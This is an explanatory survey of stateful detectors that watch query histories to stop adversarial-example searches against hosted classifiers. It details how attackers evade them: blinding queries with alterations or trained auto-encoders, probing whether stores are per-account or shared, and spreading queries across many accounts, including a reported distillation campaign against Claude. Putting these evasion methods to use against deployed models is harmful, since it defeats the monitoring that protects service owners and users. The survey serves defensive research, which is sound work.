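# Adaptive attacks on detectors that watch the query history of a machine-learning model

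## How attackers search by querying, and why a detector can see it

A stateful detector defends a machine-learning classifier that people use over a network. It stores past inputs and acts when a new one looks too much like an old one. It is meant to catch attackers who submit one trial version of an input after another in search of an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first such detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Researchers have since published both stronger detectors and adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular kind of defence. Most of this work concerns image classifiers.

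### The classifier and the attacker's goal

A hosted classifier runs on its owner's servers. A user with an account can send it an image and get back an answer, but can't see the model's weights. Without the weights, an attacker can't directly compute how each pixel affects the answer, and can only submit an image, look at the answer, change the image and submit again. A query-based attack searches for an adversarial example using only these answers.

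The change has to be small, because without a limit an attacker could make a classifier answer "bus" by replacing the image with a photograph of a bus. If *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct class and *f* gives the classifier's choice of class, then an adversarial example *x′* satisfies *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* and ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. In a targeted attack, the wrong class must also be one the attacker picked beforehand.

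Researchers measure the change in two main ways. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.05 allows every value in the image to change, but none by more than about 12 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the common test collection CIFAR-10, has 3,072 values. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculate that adding 0.05 to each value gives an l2 distance of 0.05 × √3072, or 2.77. An l2 budget of 2.77 would also allow seven values to change from 0 to 1 (√7 is about 2.65), which would exceed the l-infinity budget.

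The number of queries an attacker needs depends on what the model returns. A score-based attack uses the class probabilities, while a hard-label attack uses only the predicted class. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on a classifier that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They needed a median of 11,550 queries per image with scores and 2.7 million with labels alone. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) reports that hard-label attacks on ImageNet went from needing about a million queries per image in the earliest work to tens of thousands and then to thousands.

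### Gradients, steps and bisection

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* that most query-based attacks use some combination of three operations: estimating a gradient, taking a step and locating the decision boundary.

The gradient is the direction, among all possible small changes to the image, that moves the classifier's score fastest. Testing each colour value separately would reveal it, but for an image of 299 by 299 pixels that takes 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries for one estimate. Ilyas and colleagues instead add random noise to the whole picture at once and watch the score. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), uses the estimate

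$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[F] \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \, F(x+\sigma\delta_i)$$

Here *x* is the current image, each δᵢ is a pattern of Gaussian noise with one number per colour value, σ sets the strength of the noise, *n* is the number of noisy copies, and *F* is the score the attacker wants to raise. The sum weights each pattern by the score of its noisy copy. The patterns come in pairs, δ and −δ, so each pair contributes δ weighted by the difference between its two scores. The experiments used *n* = 50 and σ = 0.001. Noise that weak typically shifts a colour value by a quarter of one brightness level, so the attacker sends fifty nearly identical pictures.

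When the model returns only labels, adding weak noise to an image usually doesn't change the result, because every noisy copy of a clear picture of a cat is still labelled "cat". But if the image lies on the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class flips, some copies fall on one side and some on the other. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) showed that an attacker can recover the direction of the gradient by averaging the noise patterns, with a plus sign for those that produced the wrong class and a minus sign for the rest.

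Once the attacker has a direction, it moves the image one step that way. In the NES attack, this means raising or lowering every colour value by 0.01, then clipping any value that has left the perturbation budget. The attacker then estimates a new gradient at the new image and repeats the process. At fifty queries a round, the median of 11,550 queries comes to 231 rounds. Many attacks shorten their steps as they go, which helps them converge and packs the later queries closer together.

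Bisection is used mainly in hard-label attacks. These start with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, often one that looks nothing like the original, and move it towards the original. The attacker submits an equal blend of the two images. If the classifier gets the blend wrong, the boundary lies between the blend and the original; otherwise, it lies between the blend and the misclassified image. Each query therefore halves the interval containing the boundary. The stopping rule in HopSkipJump (HSJA) gives eighteen halvings for a 32-by-32 colour image, and the last two blends differ by less than a hundred-thousandth of the starting distance.

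### The six standard attacks

Feng and colleagues tested six attacks that recur throughout the literature on stateful detectors. NES, a score-based attack, estimates a gradient and then takes a step. Its queries in each round form a tight cluster of noisy copies of the input, and the centre of the cluster moves only slightly between rounds.

The other score-based attack uses no gradients, so it consists only of steps. *Square Attack* (2019), by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, recolours one randomly placed square at a time and keeps the change only if it moves the score the right way. Each query differs from the best image so far only within one square, and the squares shrink as the search proceeds.

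Among the hard-label attacks, HSJA uses all three operations: it bisects to the boundary, estimates a direction there, steps along it and bisects again. The first estimate uses 100 noisy copies, and the number grows with the square root of the round number. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps this loop but draws the noise from a smaller family of patterns, such as smooth, low-frequency ones, because ordinary noise gives a poor estimate. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an estimate from 100 ordinary noisy copies has an expected cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with the true gradient, where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. Noise from a family with one sixteenth as many dimensions raised this to about 0.06, but the attacker still has to send many batches of near-copies.

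The oldest of the six is the Boundary attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced. It makes a small random move sideways, at a constant distance from the original, and if the classifier is still wrong, it makes a small move towards the original. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, these moves count as taking a step and locating the boundary. The attack adjusts its sideways moves so that about half of them are still misclassified. This keeps the moves short enough for the boundary to look flat, and it also makes the queries similar to each other.

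SurFree also combines steps with bisection and estimates no gradient. Maho and colleagues objected to "bombarding the model with small perturbations around the boundary point" because the adversarial example does not improve during those queries. SurFree picks a random direction, tries a few points on an arc from the current image towards the original, and bisects the angle once it finds a point that works. It needs fewer queries than the others to make the same early progress, but the last queries of each bisection are still nearly identical.

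### What the detector relies on

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, who introduced HSJA, noted that a system might treat a burst of similar queries as fraud, and gave this as one reason to want attacks that need fewer queries. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) developed the same observation into a general argument in *Blacklight*, a detector with one memory for all accounts. The final adversarial example must lie within the perturbation budget of the original, so the attacker must submit at least two images that are nearly identical, and ordinary users rarely do that.

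This accurately describes the six attacks, but it need not hold for every attack. The budget limits how far the final image can differ from the original, but it doesn't limit the images submitted before the final one, and an attacker who has the original and already knows its class need not submit it. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations*, make the more careful claim that known attacks typically generate similar queries. They note that innocent sources do so too, such as a surveillance camera that sends successive frames of the same scene.

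A stateful detector wraps several parts around the classifier, and Feng and colleagues give them names that fit nearly every design:

- The feature extractor turns each incoming image into a compact code, for example the output of a small neural network or a set of hashes (short fingerprints computed from the pixels).
- The query store holds the codes of past queries, either for each account separately or for all accounts together. It has a finite size, so old entries eventually go.
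- The similarity procedure measures how far a new code lies from the nearest codes in the store.
- The threshold is the distance below which the detector declares a collision, the event in which a new query counts as too similar to a stored one.
- The action is what follows a collision, usually a rejected query or a banned account.

Suppose an attacker sends a photograph of a cat to a classifier protected by such a detector. The extractor computes a code, the similarity procedure finds nothing close to it in the store, and the classifier returns its scores. The detector keeps the code. The attacker then sends the same photograph with a little NES noise. Its code almost equals the stored one, so the distance falls below the threshold and the detector rejects the query. The attacker receives no score, so this noise pattern adds nothing to the gradient estimate. The detector also stores the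 rejected query's code, so the next noisy copy will have two close neighbours. Other designs require more evidence but respond more severely. The 2019 detector averages the distance to the fifty nearest codes, so a single near-copy passes, but after a collision the attacker loses the account.

### How researchers keep score

The attack success rate is the share of attempted images for which the attacker finds a valid adversarial example within the query limit. It means little without that limit and the budget. Feng and colleagues allow 100,000 queries per image and a budget of 0.05 on photographs, in l-infinity or in an l2 distance normalised for image size. Ilyas and colleagues let their score-based attack run to a million queries. Papers on detectors often average query counts over successful attacks only, so an attack that succeeds on a few easy images and fails on all the others can appear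 to need very few queries.

To measure a defense, Chen, Carlini and Wagner count how many times the detector fires before the attack succeeds. If every detection closes an account, this is also roughly the number of accounts an attacker needs to produce one adversarial example. Li, Shan and colleagues use two measures. Attack detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector catches before they succeed, and query coverage is the share of an attack's queries that it flags. A detector that flags only a few of each attack's queries, and lets the model answer the rest, can detect every attack without stopping any of them.

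A detector can improve any of these numbers by flagging more queries, so they have to be read alongside the false positive rate, the share of ordinary queries that it wrongly flags. The 2019 paper set its threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger it if they arrived in random order. Some earlier work on detecting single adversarial inputs had accepted 5%, about fifty times as many. A rate of 0.1% still means a thousand wrongly flagged queries in every million, even on a random stream of unrelated images, which is an easy test for the detector.

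The choice of attacker matters more than the choice of measure. An off-the-shelf NES attack sends its fifty near-copies whether or not a detector is present, so catching it shows only that the detector works against attackers who do not know it exists. Chen, Carlini and Wagner called such a test a useful but insufficient first step, and went on to attack their own defence. They had good reason to, because many defences for models whose weights the attacker holds had looked promising and then failed against attacks designed specifically for them. An adaptive test assumes that the attacker knows how this type of detector works, though perhaps not its secret details, such as the weights of the feature extractor, and can change the attack accordingly.

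### Attacks that leave no history

Some attacks can evade any such detector, however good its matching. An attacker who will accept any error, rather than an error on a particular image, can submit unrelated pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. With the 92% accurate CIFAR-10 classifier of the 2019 study, that takes about 13 tries.

Transfer attacks are the more serious case. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, uses its weights to compute an adversarial example, and sends the hosted classifier only the finished image. Adversarial examples often work on models other than the one they were made for, and with a single query the detector has no related queries to compare. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say their approach cannot detect this. They also measured how often such attacks succeed, using a substitute trained on the same data as the target, which favours the attacker.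 A simple one-step method fooled the unprotected classifier on 73.8% of images. A stronger optimisation method fooled it on 59.1% when any wrong class counted as success and 18.8% when the attacker needed a specific class.

To remedy this, they paired the detector with ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender trains the classifier on adversarial examples made with several other models. The three success rates fell to 14.4%, 16.4% and 1.0%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

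## 2019: the first detector and the first attempts to disguise queries

Researchers had already used query histories to detect a different attack, model copying. A copier sends a hosted classifier many inputs, records the answers and trains its own model on them. It can then stop paying for the original and use the copy for transfer attacks. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) built a detector for model copying in *PRADA*.

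Copiers then typically began with a few real images and made more by shifting each one by a fixed amount. PRADA measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query of the same class from the same account. An ordinary customer's distances form roughly a bell curve, while a copier's cluster at a few values. PRADA scores the fit with the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a good fit, and raises an alarm when the score drops below a threshold. One attack on a handwritten-digit classifier sent 100 real images before switching to synthetic ones, and PRADA raised the alarm at query 120. None of the simulated ordinary users set it off.

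PRADA tests the shape of the whole distribution of distances between queries, so a copier can evade it by adding dummy queries that restore the expected shape. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten dummies for every useful query, for example 14,274 dummies to cover 1,600 useful queries. They call these figures a lower bound, since they only added suitable distances to the list and did not make the images. When they tried to make real dummies from random noise or noisy photographs, either PRADA still detected the attack or they had to search thousands of candidates to find one usable image. Copiers later found an easier way to avoid detection. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA catches older attacks that synthesise their queries but is unsuitable against newer ones such as KnockoffNets, which can copy a model by sending it images from another collection.

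### The similarity detector

The detector that Chen and colleagues published in 2019 checks whether a new query lies close to many earlier queries from the same account, which is a narrower test than PRADA's. Dummy queries don't dilute this evidence, because the similar queries remain in the query store. They help only if the attacker sends enough to push the old entries out, which costs money.

The simplest measure of closeness would be the l2 distance between two images, which PRADA used. But shifting or rotating a picture slightly changes almost every pixel value, so a picture and its shifted copy can be far apart by this measure. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, the similarity encoder, to turn each image into a code of 256 numbers. They started with a network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 76% accuracy, replaced its last layer and trained it further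 on pairs of images with the loss

$$L = \|e_i - e_p\|^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|^2\right)$$

The first term pulls together *e*ᵢ and *e*ₚ, the codes of an image and a slightly altered copy of it. The second takes the codes of two unrelated images, *e*ⱼ and *e*ₙ, and pushes them apart until the distance between them reaches the margin *m* = √10, about 3.16. Each code also has a twelfth as many numbers as its image, and the service doesn't have to keep its customers' pictures.

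For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest codes in that account's store and averages their distances. It raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues chose to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. Feng and colleagues, who later attacked the same detector, used a threshold of 1.44, less than half the training margin.

The choice of 50 neighbours is a compromise. With more neighbours, the designers can raise the threshold without flagging more ordinary images, and a higher threshold forces an attacker to spread its queries further apart. But the detector can't flag anything until it has stored that many codes. The usable threshold rose steeply up to about 50 neighbours and then levelled off.

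After a detection, the service bans the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries, and can clear the stored codes. Chen and colleagues tested this only on CIFAR-10, with a classifier that returned labels without probabilities. The encoder doesn't carry over to other kinds of images, so *AdvQDet* (2024), which compares several detectors, gives no ImageNet results for this one.

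### What a detection count means

The first test used ordinary attacks that didn't disguise their queries. Each had to make the model assign a CIFAR-10 image to a randomly chosen wrong class, within an l-infinity budget of 0.05. After each detection, the attack continued as if from a new account.

Both attacks always succeeded. The Boundary attack took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 detections. The label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. It needs so many queries because it has to estimate the score of each noisy copy by sending 50 further variations and counting how many get the target label.

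These counts depend almost entirely on the length of the attacks. The detector needs 50 stored codes before it can detect an attack, so the first detection can't come before query 51. The store is then empty, so the next detection can't come before query 102. An attack that never evades the detector therefore triggers one detection per 51 queries. Dividing 14,720 by 51 gives 288.6, and dividing 325,200 by 51 gives 6,376.5.

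A low detection count can thus mean that an attack was stealthy or only that it was short. Telling these apart requires comparing the count with its maximum possible value, which is the number of queries divided by 51.

Under the same rule, the detector can flag at most 2% of an attack's queries. When Li and colleagues re-tested it with five attacks, it first detected them after 52 to 54 queries on average and flagged 1.0% to 1.8% of queries. Attackers who continued after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The detector's protection therefore depends on banning the attacker's account and on how much a new one costs.

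### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues then tried to defeat their own detector. Their general method, query blinding, takes its name from blind signatures, a cryptographic technique in which a person signs a message without seeing it. An attacker who wants the model's answer for an image *x* sends other images and works the answer out from the replies. This takes two functions:

$$b(x; s) = \{x'_1, \dots, x'_n\}, \qquad r\big(f(x'_1), \dots, f(x'_n)\big) \approx f(x)$$

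The blinding function *b* uses a random seed *s* to turn *x* into one or more images, each at least a set distance from *x*. The revealing function *r* estimates the answer for *x* from the classifier's answers *f* for those images.

In most of the experiments, the blinding function makes one altered copy, and the revealing function simply assumes that the original would have got the same label. Chen and colleagues tried eight alterations:

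- adding uniform noise;
- adding Gaussian noise;
- shifting the picture;
- rotating it;
- cropping it and enlarging it to the old size;
- multiplying all colour values by one factor;
- adding one constant to all of them, which changes the brightness;
- reducing the contrast.

The strength of each alteration was random, up to a limit that gave an average l2 change of about 2.32. This allowed a shift of less than half a pixel, a rotation of up to about three degrees, or a brightness change of up to 23 of the 255 levels. A second round used stronger versions of three alterations, with an average change of 5.10, just above the 5.07 threshold of a simplified baseline detector that compared raw pixels.

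The encoder had an advantage in these tests because its designers had trained it on the same eight alterations, at the strengths used in the first round.

### A learned disguise

The alterations above are generic, and an attacker can train a better one. An auto-encoder is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs an image, normally one as close to the input as possible. Chen and colleagues trained a randomised auto-encoder α to do something else. Two outputs for the same picture should look very different from each other, yet the classifier should give both the label of the original. The loss was

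$$\ell(x) = H\big(f'(\alpha(x; s)),\, f'(x)\big) - c \cdot \min\big(\|\alpha(x; s_1) - \alpha(x; s_2)\|^2,\; d^2\big)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy *H*, is small when the disguised image gets the same classification as the original. The second rewards distance between two disguises made with different random seeds, and the constant *c*, set to 1, balances the two terms. The reward stops growing at distance *d*, because otherwise the network could keep increasing it by distorting the image until it was unrecognisable. The researchers tried values of *d* between 2 and 20 and settled on 10. Since an attacker wouldn't have the target's weights, the researchers used a substitute classifier *f′*, trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images.

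Random disguises can also fail because, among thousands of them, some will resemble each other by chance. An attacker can check each candidate against its own past queries before sending it, and draw a new one if it is too close to any of them. A better method is to generate a large pool of disguised images first and treat each as a point in a graph, with a line between any two that a detector would match. The attacker then looks for a large independent set, meaning a group of points with no lines between them. Finding the largest one is computationally intractable in general, but simple approximations gave groups about twice as large as checking one query at a time.

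This plan is based on a rough approximation of the detector, in which it compares raw pixels and flags a single close match. The real detector compares secret codes and averages fifty distances. Chen and colleagues report that the selection still reduced detections, but they don't give separate figures for its effect.

### A local substitute model

The hybrid attack avoids sending near-copies of the original image. The attacker adds strong noise to it, at least 0.09 on the 0-to-1 colour scale, and has the classifier label the results. The attacker also makes copies with noise of at most 0.01 but, instead of sending them, assumes they belong to the same class as the original. This is true unless the original lies very close to a decision boundary. The attacker then trains a small substitute model on both groups and uses its weights to compute an adversarial example, hoping that it also fools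 the classifier.

Under this scheme, the attacker has no labels for images with noise between 0.01 and 0.09, even though the adversarial example may differ from the original by up to 0.05. The substitute model therefore has to approximate the decision boundary without labeled examples from most of the range the attack can use.

Chen and colleagues set the noise level to 0.09 for the attacker, which helped because a real attacker wouldn't know how much noise was enough. The targeted version still failed because random noise rarely produced images of the target class. They evaluated only an untargeted version that aimed at the next most likely class.

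### What the disguises achieved

The table compares the number of detections in these experiments with the maximum possible under the rule of one detection per 51 queries. Query and detection counts are averages over successful runs. In the disguised NES attacks, the attacker took two samples for each score estimate instead of 50, which made the attacks much shorter.

| Attack and disguise | Success rate | Queries | Maximum detections | Actual detections |
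|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, uniform noise | 1% | 15,700 | 308 | 308 |
| NES, shift | 4% | 6,710 | 132 | 131 |
| NES, rotation | 7% | 10,200 | 200 | 198 |
| NES, crop and resize | 7% | 6,130 | 120 | 119 |
| NES, contrast | 23% | 11,200 | 220 | 219 |
| NES, colour scaling | 27% | 12,600 | 247 | 246 |
| NES, brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 265 | 264 |
| NES, stronger brightness | 43% | 24,500 | 480 | 481 |
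| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 263 | 97 |
| Boundary, none | 100% | 14,700 | 288 | 288 |
| Boundary, brightness | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | 473 |
| Boundary, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 671 | 240 |
| Hybrid, untargeted | 14% | 8,192 | 161 | 82 |

None of the simple alterations hid the queries from the detector, which fired about as often as it could with each one. Changing the brightness worked best only because it disrupted the search least. NES with Gaussian noise never succeeded, so the table has no row for it.

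For the three stronger alterations, the encoder raised the number of detections four- to eightfold over the baseline that compared raw pixels. With stronger brightness changes, for example, the full detector fired 481 times and the baseline 60. The encoder had been trained on weaker versions of the same alterations and recognised the stronger ones too.

The auto-encoder evaded the detector, setting off 97 of the 263 detections possible for an attack of that length. The proportion was almost the same with the Boundary attack. The auto-encoder was the only disguise in the table that the similarity encoder had not been trained on. It set off just 12 detections against the pixel baseline, which is unsurprising because its loss rewarded distance between pixels. Chen and colleagues suggested that an attacker might do better by training the auto-encoder against a substitute for the similarity encoder,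 but they didn't try it.

The hybrid attack avoided half of the possible detections but succeeded only 14% of the time. The untargeted transfer attacks in the same study did much better without any trial queries, but they needed the classifier's training data, which the hybrid attack doesn't need.

These averages make the weaker attacks look better than they were because they exclude failed attempts. The figure of 308 detections for uniform noise comes from a single success in 100 attempts. A failed attempt could use all 200,000 allowed queries, enough to trigger about 3,900 detections.

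Chen and colleagues also repeated the best attacks on a classifier with ensemble adversarial training, the defence they had added against transfer attacks. NES now succeeded on 17% of images and the hybrid on 5%. The Boundary attack still succeeded on 95% and was detected 391 times, again the maximum for an attack of its length.

### Why hiding a query spoils the search

To guide the search, the attacker has to measure how the model's answer changes between two nearly identical images. Standard NES noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by an l2 distance of about 0.055 (0.001 × √3072). The weaker disguises move it by 2.32, about 42 times as far. The returned label therefore depends far more on the random disguise than on the small change the attacker wanted to test.

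Averaging over many disguises recovers some of the information. When Chen and colleagues took 50 samples per estimate instead of two, the success rate rose from 7% to 50% with rotation and from 27% to 83% with colour scaling. But the colour-scaling attack then took about 337,000 queries instead of 12,600, and detections rose from 246 to 6,614.

Brightness changes affect the Boundary attack differently. They corrupt the record of recent trials that the attack uses to set its step length, so it shortens its steps too much and stalls before it gets within the budget. Forcing longer steps didn't help, because the attack no longer converged.

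Li and colleagues later measured how much disguising queries reduced an attack's success, testing against Blacklight with 20 runs for each setting. HopSkipJump succeeded in 95% of runs when they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to every query. At 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness level, it succeeded in 20%. The Boundary attack tolerated disguises much better, succeeding in 90% of runs with shifts, rotations or zooms, whereas Chen and colleagues had found 2% with brightness changes. The difference may be partly due to the perturbation budget, which was an l2 distance in the later test and an l-infinity distance in the earlier one. Blacklight detected every successful run.

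Feng and colleagues tried blinding against newer detectors in 2023, using random rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts and zooms of up to 10%. Apart from Square Attack, no attack succeeded on more than 4% of images. They found that in the failed attacks, queries escaped detection but the search had no clear direction. Square Attack reached 33% on CIFAR-10 against Blacklight, but its successes took only two queries on average, so they came more from lucky first moves than from searching.

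*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports a similar average success rate, about 8%, against Blacklight and PIHA, a later detector that also compares image hashes. But on photographs of celebrities, the blinded Boundary attack succeeded against Blacklight on 96% of images, while Feng and colleagues had recorded 0% for the same combination. Feng and colleagues stopped a run at its first rejection, and the later study may have let its runs continue, which could explain some of the gap. Blinding has usually failed, but the result can depend heavily on how the test treats a rejection.

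### When the classifier returns scores

All the 2019 results in the table assume that the attacker sees only labels. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe a blinding method for score-based attacks that does work. The attacker picks a random direction *u* of length 1 and sends two images, at distances *d* and *d* + *h* from *x* along that direction. If *y*₀ and *y*₁ are the scores that come back, then

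$$F(x) \approx y_0 + \frac{d}{h}\,(y_0 - y_1)$$

The attacker uses the two scores to calculate how fast the score changes along *u*, then extrapolates in a straight line back to *x*, which it never sends. The method relies on neural networks often behaving almost linearly over short distances. Extrapolating magnifies any departure from a straight line by *d*/*h*, but averaging over several directions reduces the error.

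The two images of a pair lie close together, but the next pair lies in a new random direction. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so different pairs are about 1.4 times *d* apart. A detector that needs fifty close neighbours therefore finds few. Chen and colleagues state that this kind of attack let score-based NES succeed against their detector, but they don't give a success rate. They concluded that their defence did not extend to classifiers that return scores.

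### How much a ban reveals

The strongest disguise would be designed against the encoder itself, but the service keeps the encoder secret. An attacker can't submit an image and get its code back, or check whether two images match. It can only observe when an account gets banned.

Chen and colleagues calculated how much this could reveal. The attacker opens an account, sends 50 queries to fill the store, and then sends queries that each have a probability *p* of triggering the ban. It learns which query did so. The information in that observation, in bits, is

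$$\frac{-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{p}$$

The most efficient choice is *p* ≈ 1/18. The ban then comes after 18 further queries on average, so each account uses about 68 queries and yields about 5.6 bits. Building a substitute for a neural network typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, so the researchers expected such an attack to need thousands of accounts.

The service could also delay its bans so that each one reveals less information. If it banned accounts only when their number of queries reached a power of two, and no account sent more than about a million, a ban would reveal at most 4.4 bits. But each account could send up to twice as many queries before being banned, so a direct attack might need only half as many accounts. With finer steps, each 10% above the last, accounts could send at most 10% more queries, and the auto-encoder attack would need about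 88 accounts instead of 97.

This argument is weak because it assumes that the attacker wants to copy the encoder. The attacker may only want one number, such as the least noise that avoids a collision, and 5.6 bits are in principle enough to narrow a range of values to about a fiftieth of its width. OARS, a 2023 attack by Feng and colleagues, relies on learning this kind of information from rejections and bans.

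### The price of staying undetected

Chen and colleagues also estimated what an attack would cost someone who used a single account and was never caught. They unrealistically favored the attacker by assuming they knew in advance which queries would trigger a detection. Just before each of those queries, the attacker would have to get their old queries out of the store.

If the store keeps queries for a fixed time, the attacker has to wait for them to expire. The auto-encoder attack would have to wait 97 times, which would take 9,700 hours, or more than a year, if the store keeps queries for 100 hours. If the store instead keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can flush it by sending 10,000 random images. Doing this 97 times takes 970,000 queries. At one cloud service's price of $1.50 per thousand queries, one adversarial example would cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 for the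 best attack on an undefended model. Storing the codes would cost the service less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

The $1,500 applies only if opening new accounts is expensive. Flushing the store once costs $15, so an attacker who can get a new account for less than that would accept the ban and switch accounts. Chen and colleagues assumed that sign-up requirements such as a credit card or phone number would make accounts expensive. Li and colleagues rejected that assumption the following year.

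The estimate also depends on attacks needing many queries. The undisguised attacks in the 2019 tests took at least 14,700 queries, but more efficient ones appeared within months. Feng and colleagues later ran an undisguised Square Attack against the same detector. It succeeded on 98% of images, with an average of 67 queries and two accounts. About 50 of those queries were used to find out how the detector banned accounts. Square Attack had an easier task than the 2019 attacks because it had access to the model's scores and any wrong class counted as a success.

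## Spreading queries over many accounts, and the shared memory built to stop it

The 2019 detector stores each account's queries separately, and its only penalty is to ban the account. An attacker who switches to a new account starts with an empty query store but keeps everything the search has found, including the best image so far. Li and colleagues concluded that such a detector can't stop an attacker with enough accounts, and they described two ways to use multiple accounts.

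An attacker with many accounts can carry on from another account after each ban. In an attack that Li and colleagues traced, the detector caught 6 of 328 queries, but the model answered the rest and the attack succeeded. The attacker can also avoid bans altogether by using a spare account to find out roughly how many similar queries lead to one. If it takes about 50, the attacker can send 30 from each account and never trigger the detector.

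When Li and colleagues extended their re-test of the detector to eight attacks, the attacks that continued after each ban succeeded exactly as often as they did without a detector. PRADA, the older detector for model copying, did no better. It needed 111 to 115 queries before raising an alarm, about twice as many as the 2019 detector, so an attacker would use up accounts about half as fast.

### One attacker posing as many

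Security researchers call this kind of impersonation a Sybil attack. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files or run calculations for each other without a central operator. Such networks guard against faulty or hostile machines by giving the same task to several of them. This fails if one machine is posing as several under different names.

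When nobody vouches for two names, a computer could test whether they belong to different machines by giving each name a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. But Douceur showed that a machine with ten times the power of the weakest honest participant can solve ten puzzles at once and pass as ten machines. If the tests happen at different times, even a weak machine can pass as any number of machines by solving the puzzles one after another. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible in a large network, except under unrealistic assumptions.

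This impossibility result doesn't apply to a hosted classifier, because its owner issues the accounts and so acts as a central authority. The owner can ask for a credit card or phone number, but then depends on other companies to limit how many cards or numbers one person can get. Douceur warned that a seemingly unrelated change elsewhere can weaken such checks. Whether bans work therefore depends on how many accounts an attack needs and what each one costs.

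### How many accounts an attack needs

In 2023, Feng and colleagues ran the six standard attacks, undisguised, against the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10 and counted the accounts used. Their figures include about 50 queries and one account for a preliminary test of how the service stores queries.

| Attack | Model returns | Goal | Success rate | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | scores | any wrong class | 98% | 67 | 2 |
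| SurFree | label | any wrong class | 100% | 146 | 3 |
| Boundary | label | any wrong class | 100% | 680 | 14 |
| NES | scores | chosen class | 100% | 861 | 18 |
| QEBA | label | chosen class | 100% | 948 | 19 |
| HSJA | label | chosen class | 100% | 1,063 | 21 |

None of these attacks evaded the detector. In every row except NES, the number of accounts equals the query count divided by 51, rounded up. For NES, that calculation gives 17. The attacks needed few accounts because they used few queries. An attacker who stopped at 50 queries per account would never trigger a ban, and would need 22 accounts for the longest attack.

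The Boundary attack set off 288 detections in the 2019 tests but needed only 14 accounts in those by Feng and colleagues. Much of that drop comes from an easier task, since the later tests accepted any wrong class within an l2 budget. Li and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because all their attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier had to reach a chosen class. The Boundary attack took 6,082 queries on average and QEBA took 1,009. These would correspond to about 120 and 20 accounts, so the more efficient search would need about a sixth as many.

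The defender could respond by banning accounts after fewer similar queries, but Feng and colleagues point out that this would greatly increase the false positive rate, according to the original analysis of the 2019 detector.

The attacker uses the preliminary test to find out whether the service keeps one store per account or one for everybody. The attacker sends the same image repeatedly from account A until the service rejects it or bans the account. If neither happens within a set number of tries, the service probably has no stateful detector. Otherwise, the attacker sends the image once from account B. A shared store already holds the copies from A, so the detector reacts at once. If the stores are separate, B's is empty and the model responds normally. The attacker may then do best to run an ordinary attack across several accounts.

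The test requires the queries sent from A, one query from B and one extra account. The attacker can use the query from B as the first step of the attack. The result is reliable only if the service has no other way to tell that both accounts belong to the same person.

### What accounts cost in practice

Neither Li and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues give a price for an account. Both treat it as negligible, citing Douceur's paper and a study of fake accounts on a social network. But Douceur's result concerns systems in which nobody controls who gets an identity, so it is weak evidence about the price of an account with a paid service.

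The price of an account matters because each one allows only 51 queries before it is banned. At $1.50 per thousand queries, those 51 cost about eight cents, so accounts become the attacker's main expense if each costs more than that. But 21 accounts would have to cost about $70 each to match the $1,500 that Chen and colleagues estimated for an attacker who avoids bans by flushing the store.

AI companies have recently reported campaigns that used large networks of accounts to copy their language models, a practice they call distillation. Copying a model is a different attack from crafting adversarial examples, but the reports show how many accounts a well-funded party can obtain.

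In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. The companies had used commercial proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The three companies had not responded publicly when the trade publication TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

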